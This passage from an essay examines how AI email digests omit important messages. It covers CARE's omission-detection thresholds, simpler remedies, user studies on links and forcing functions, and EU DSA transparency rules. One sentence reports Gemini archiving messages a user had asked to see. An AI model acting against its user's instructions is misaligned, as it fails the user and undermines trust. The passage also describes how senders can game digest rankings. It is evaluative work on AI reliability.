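A digest can also favor people who learn to write for it. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* compares this to search engine optimization, which means getting web pages ranked higher. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), a study of AI product recommendations, sorts writing for AI systems into three levels: citing real credentials, using vague phrases such as "clinically proven", and inventing studies or endorsements.

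The email equivalents would be putting a real deadline in the subject line, labelling a routine offer "time-sensitive", and making up a final notice. The first helps the reader, like the action items that one Microsoft employee wrote into emails for the briefing software. The other two take up lines that should go to more important messages. A salesperson can also send different versions to thousands of people to learn which wording gets through.

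People who don't write with software in mind would lose out, such as a school secretary who mentions a new pickup point in the third paragraph of a newsletter. To measure this, a tester could make two copies of an inbox with the same important messages, add ten sales emails in plain language to one and the same ten in urgent language to the other, and count the important messages each digest omits.

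## Ways to expose omissions, and what they cost

A method for exposing omissions is worthwhile only if it reveals enough of them to justify using some of the attention the digest saved. CARE, a system by Bedi and colleagues, is the most precise attempt to control this tradeoff.

### How CARE sets its thresholds

CARE takes a finished medical summary and highlights sentences in the source that are probably important and missing. A language model, GPT-5-mini, rates every source sentence five times for importance and five times for coverage. Each rating is 1, 0.5 or 0, and CARE averages them. It then applies two thresholds:

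highlight a sentence if importance ≥ τ and (1 − coverage) ≥ γ

Low thresholds reveal more omissions but give the doctor more to read. To choose τ and γ, CARE uses a set of calibration documents in which a stronger model, GPT-5, has already labeled the true omissions. For each document it calculates:

loss = true omissions not highlighted ÷ all true omissions

A document with no omissions has a loss of zero. Bedi and colleagues set a target of 15% for the average loss. They guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the chosen thresholds will keep the average at or below that target on future documents of the same kind.

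CARE tests up to 441 pairs of thresholds in an order fixed in advance, starting with the pair that highlights everything. Each test checks whether the calibration documents rule out an average loss above 15%, and testing stops at the first pair that fails. CARE then uses the passing pair that highlights the fewest sentences. The fixed order matters because someone who tried all 441 pairs freely and kept the best would sometimes pick one that did well only by chance.

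The guarantee applies to the two thresholds calibrated together, so a developer can't calibrate one and then add the other. Suppose there are 100 true omissions and an importance threshold misses 15 of them, which is the most the target allows. If the developer then adds a coverage threshold that wrongly discards a fifth of the remaining 85, another 17 are lost and the total loss is 32%. When Bedi and colleagues tried this, the average loss ranged from 18.8% to 49.8% and exceeded the target on all five collections of documents.

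Separate calibration can still work if each threshold gets only half of the allowance, because the two losses then can't add up to more than 15%. But this is often wasteful. On conversations between doctors and patients, it highlighted 65% of the source, compared with 29% when CARE set the thresholds together. (On short radiology reports it highlighted less than CARE did.)

| Documents | Source length ÷ summary length | Omissions highlighted | Source sentences highlighted | Documents with an omission still hidden |
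|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 1.6 | 90% | 26% | 3% |
| Doctor–patient conversations | 1.8 | 89% | 29% | 12% |
| Hospital stays | 6.7 | 90% | 62% | 63% |
| Sets of notes from one admission | 10.0 | 91% | 66% | 94% |
| Biomedical articles | 12.9 | 92% | 72% | 56% |

The average loss met the target everywhere, at 2% to 10%. But highlighting 72% of an article's sentences at random would reveal about 72% of its omissions, and CARE reveals only about 20 percentage points more than that. On the conversations, it reveals three times as many omissions as random highlighting would. CARE is therefore least efficient on the most heavily condensed documents, and a digest condenses its sources more than any of these summaries do. Nobody has tested CARE on an inbox, which may be easier to sort than a hospital record if it is full of obvious junk.

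The last column of the table shows the limits of a guarantee about averages. CARE can reveal nine in ten omissions and still leave at least one hidden in nearly every long record. A reader who must not miss a single contract would need a stricter guarantee and would have to read much more.

Revealing the last omissions requires highlighting much more of the source. On the conversations, thresholds that highlighted 8% of the source revealed 49% of the omissions. Highlighting 17% revealed 72%, highlighting 29% revealed 89%, and highlighting 65% revealed 97%.

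### What clinicians did with the highlights

Bedi and colleagues also ran a small trial in which three clinicians, all co-authors, completed 75 reviews of AI summaries. The screen showed CARE's highlights in 37 of the reviews, chosen at random.

| | Without CARE | With CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked or CARE highlighted | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50.4% | 60.3% |
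| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

The rise from 50.4% to 79.0% without taking more time is impressive, but it includes every omission CARE highlighted, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The increase in omissions that clinicians marked themselves could be due to chance (p = 0.08). After clinicians edited the summaries, an automated check found that omissions had fallen by about 12 percentage points in both groups. So CARE showed clinicians more omissions, but there is no evidence yet that it led to better summaries.

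Only 17.7% of CARE's highlights were true omissions, but the clinicians' own marks were correct slightly less often. The trial used an earlier version of CARE whose highlights covered only 56.7% of the omissions, so the current version might help more. The clinician who struggled most to find omissions marked 20% of them without CARE and 33% with it, which suggests that a checker may be most useful to the least thorough readers.

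### Why the guarantee may fail for an inbox

CARE's guarantee assumes that future documents resemble the calibration documents. An inbox changes when its owner takes a new job, buys a house or enrolls a child in school. CARE can tolerate some change. When Bedi and colleagues applied thresholds from one collection to another, the average loss stayed within the target in 19 of 20 cases and reached 15.5% in the other. But the guarantee doesn't cover such transfers, and they worked mostly because the loss was usually below the target to begin with.

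None of the people who wrote those documents were trying to influence the software. If salespeople learn that "time-sensitive" raises a message's importance score, their mail will fill the list of possible omissions. That wastes the reader's time but doesn't break the guarantee, which only limits how many true omissions stay hidden. A sender who wants to be overlooked can break the guarantee. For example, a company that doesn't want customers to cancel over a price rise can announce it in the fourth paragraph of a dull update.

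Mornings with no omissions also weaken the guarantee, because each counts as a loss of zero. If the digest omits something important on only one morning in five, the checker can miss 75% of the omissions on those mornings and still average a 15% loss. If omissions occur on fewer than 15% of mornings, a checker that never highlights anything will meet the target. A developer could avoid this by calibrating only on mornings when the digest left out something important.

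Someone also has to label the messages from the mornings used for calibration. With a 15% target and 95% confidence, CARE needs at least 19 labeled documents before it can accept any thresholds. When calibrated on 25 doctor–patient conversations, it highlighted about two-thirds of each conversation, and with 75 it highlighted about a third. A reader who labeled every message from 25 mornings might therefore still get a checker that highlights most of the inbox.

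Pooling labels from many users would be quicker, but the guarantee would apply to the average user. Readers also disagree about what matters. When Bedi and colleagues rescored the same highlights on 15 conversations using two clinicians' own labels, the average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. The samples are small, but readers could disagree even more about a personal inbox. CARE also counts every omission equally, although it could weight them by harm if reliable weights were available.

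Model fees are a lesser problem, at $0.003 to $0.87 per document. OmitEHR, which ranks omissions by what doctors usually include, requires less reading than CARE but provides no guarantee.

### Simpler remedies

Most products could adopt simpler remedies much sooner. The table shows several of them applied to the example inbox, where the digest left out 92 messages, including the contract deadline and the school pickup change.

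| Remedy | Reveals the contract deadline? | Reveals the school pickup? | Extra items to look at |
|---|---|---|---|
| A count of what was left out | No | No | None |
| A list of every omitted sender and subject | If the subject line shows it | If the subject line shows it | 92 |
| The same list with obvious junk grouped | If the subject line shows it | If the subject line shows it | 22, plus one line for the other 70 |
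| Five random omitted messages | 5% chance | 5% chance | 5 |
| A rule that the school always appears | No | Yes | Every message from the school |
| A rule that new senders always appear | If the lawyer is new | No | Every new sender, including salespeople |
| Links to the originals | No | No | Whatever the reader opens |
| Eight more lines | If it ranked 9th to 16th | If it ranked 9th to 16th | 8 |

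A bare count such as "92 messages left out" is nearly useless because it doesn't show whether any of them mattered. A full list of the omitted messages is complete, but reading it is much like reading the inbox. Grouping the list makes it much more practical. "70 newsletters and receipts" can take up one line, and the reader can scan the other 22 subject lines in about a minute, at three seconds each. The software has to group cautiously, because a deadline misfiled under newsletters is as hidden as before.

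The list should also be easy to reach. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes a pilot of an interface that warns people about manipulation by a chatbot.

In that 2026 pilot, people engaged less with a warning when it took more effort to reach, and one participant thought full detail on every message would be "a lot." The same pattern would suit a digest, with one visible line about what it left out and a tap to open the details. Participants also got little from warnings that repeated what they already knew, which is another argument against showing only a count.

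Random items are a poor way to catch a particular omission. Five a day would include at least one of the two missing messages on only about 11% of mornings like this one. They are useful as a slow but fair measure of how much the digest misses, including kinds of message nobody would have thought to write a rule for.

A rule that always shows messages from certain senders works well for dangers the reader can name in advance. If the school sends five messages a week and one in 20 matters, the rule adds 20 lines to the digest for each important message it saves, which most parents would accept. But the rule won't catch a message from a lawyer the reader didn't expect to hear from, and it goes out of date when the child changes schools. Ordinary code should apply the rule, because a language model may not follow it. In the Inbox Triage experiment, Gemini archived customers' messages that the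 user had asked to see.

A longer digest helps only if the missing item ranked just below the cutoff. If the filter has classed the school's message as routine, it may rank 60th, and doubling the digest will mostly add newsletters. In the example, better selection would reveal both missing messages without making the digest longer.

### Links help people who click them

Links to original messages can reveal a detail that a digest line leaves out, but not a message that the digest skips entirely. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured how much links help with answers that people can check in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). They gave 308 people eight difficult yes-or-no and either-or questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI system. Half of the answers were wrong, and half came with links to sources.

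When a wrong answer had no explanation, links lowered the share of people who agreed with it from 78.2% to 68.2%. Links raised agreement with correct answers from 67.2% to 73.4%. An explanation without links made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers.

Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. On questions where people clicked, they spent about twice as long (2.11 minutes vs. 1.08) and were right more often (60.1% vs. 49.2%). People chose whether to click, so clicking may not have caused all of the difference. When the AI was wrong and people clicked, only 37% ended up with the right answer.

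When the AI was wrong, links also raised people's average confidence in their own answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. This is a risk for digests, because eight well-sourced lines may make the whole digest seem reliable, even though the links are no evidence that it is complete.

### Why feedback teaches a digest to show less

Feedback can't correct an omission that the reader never discovers. Over 30 mornings like the example, a reader who discovers one miss in ten could complain about all 120 needless newsletters but only six of the 60 missing messages. Software that learns from these complaints will get 20 reasons to show less for every reason to show more.

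Asking the reader to rate a few omitted messages would supply some of the missing evidence. Rating five chosen at random each day would turn up about three more important messages in 30 days. Choosing the five from the 22 that aren't obvious junk would turn up about 14, if both of the important messages omitted each day were among those 22. The developer would have to correct for the uneven sampling before using the ratings to estimate recall.

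### Making readers think before they accept

Another approach is to change how people read, using cognitive forcing functions, which are features that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such features with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Depending on the feature, participants had to click to see the advice, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

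| When the AI named the wrong ingredient | Followed the AI | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Advice shown at once with an explanation | 64% | 8% |
| Advice with a forcing feature | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | Not applicable | 49% |

The forcing features clearly helped people when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy hard thinking. Across all questions, including those the AI got right, the features made no significant difference to performance. People who did better on the AI's mistakes also tended to trust and like the system less, which gives a company little reason to add such features.

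Later results are weaker. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts, some of which contained errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance more than the what-if questions did, but after correction for multiple comparisons, no version differed significantly from asking no questions. The abstract nevertheless describes the questions about assumptions as the most effective at reducing over-reliance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) also cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing features did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

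General warnings may not do much either. In Wang and colleagues' study, shoppers were already skeptical of AI summaries, but the summaries influenced them anyway. Islam and colleagues found that, among the researchers and students who tried CoSLR, those who expected to save more time tended to report more trust in unchecked summaries, so the people who most want a digest may be the least willing to check it.

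The effort of checking seems to matter more. *AI Watchdog* reports that in five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A grouped list of omissions takes less effort to check than the whole inbox, so it is more likely to reduce over-reliance than a warning is.

A digest could require readers to answer "What are you expecting today?" before it shows the summary. If a café owner typed "the signed contract," the digest would give an explicit answer, such as "No message found," which the owner could check, instead of just not mentioning the contract. This takes perhaps 15 seconds. It would not reveal omitted messages that the reader wasn't expecting, and nobody has tested whether readers would keep answering the question after the first week.

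### Do ranking-transparency laws cover digests?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms that use recommender systems to explain how those systems rank information. Under Article 27, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, their terms and conditions must set out the systems' main parameters "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to change them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

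This duty doesn't appear to apply to a digest of private email. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines an online platform as a hosting service that, at a user's request, stores information and disseminates it to the public, which means making it available to a potentially unlimited number of people. The Act's preamble explains that email and private messaging fall outside this definition because the sender chooses a finite number of recipients.

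Article 27 could cover a social network that selects and orders public posts in a digest on its own site. The preamble also allows for public groups and open channels, where the sender doesn't determine who receives a message. An independent assistant that summarizes the same posts probably isn't a platform, since it doesn't publish them.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that ChatGPT's search function now has duties that include risk assessments, independent audits and access to data. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI had until the end of November to comply. These duties might cover a news digest that ChatGPT builds from web searches, but they probably don't cover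 a summary of a user's connected inbox, because they apply to search.

Even where Article 27 applies, it requires an explanation of the ranking, not a list of what it left out. A company could truthfully say it ranks messages by urgency, sender and past behavior, and its users would still not know about the contract deadline.

Article 38 of the Act might reveal more. It requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling (automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone). A digest without profiling would be worse at selecting news about a school that matters to a particular reader. But the reader could compare it with the personalized version to find out which items the software had left out because of profiling.
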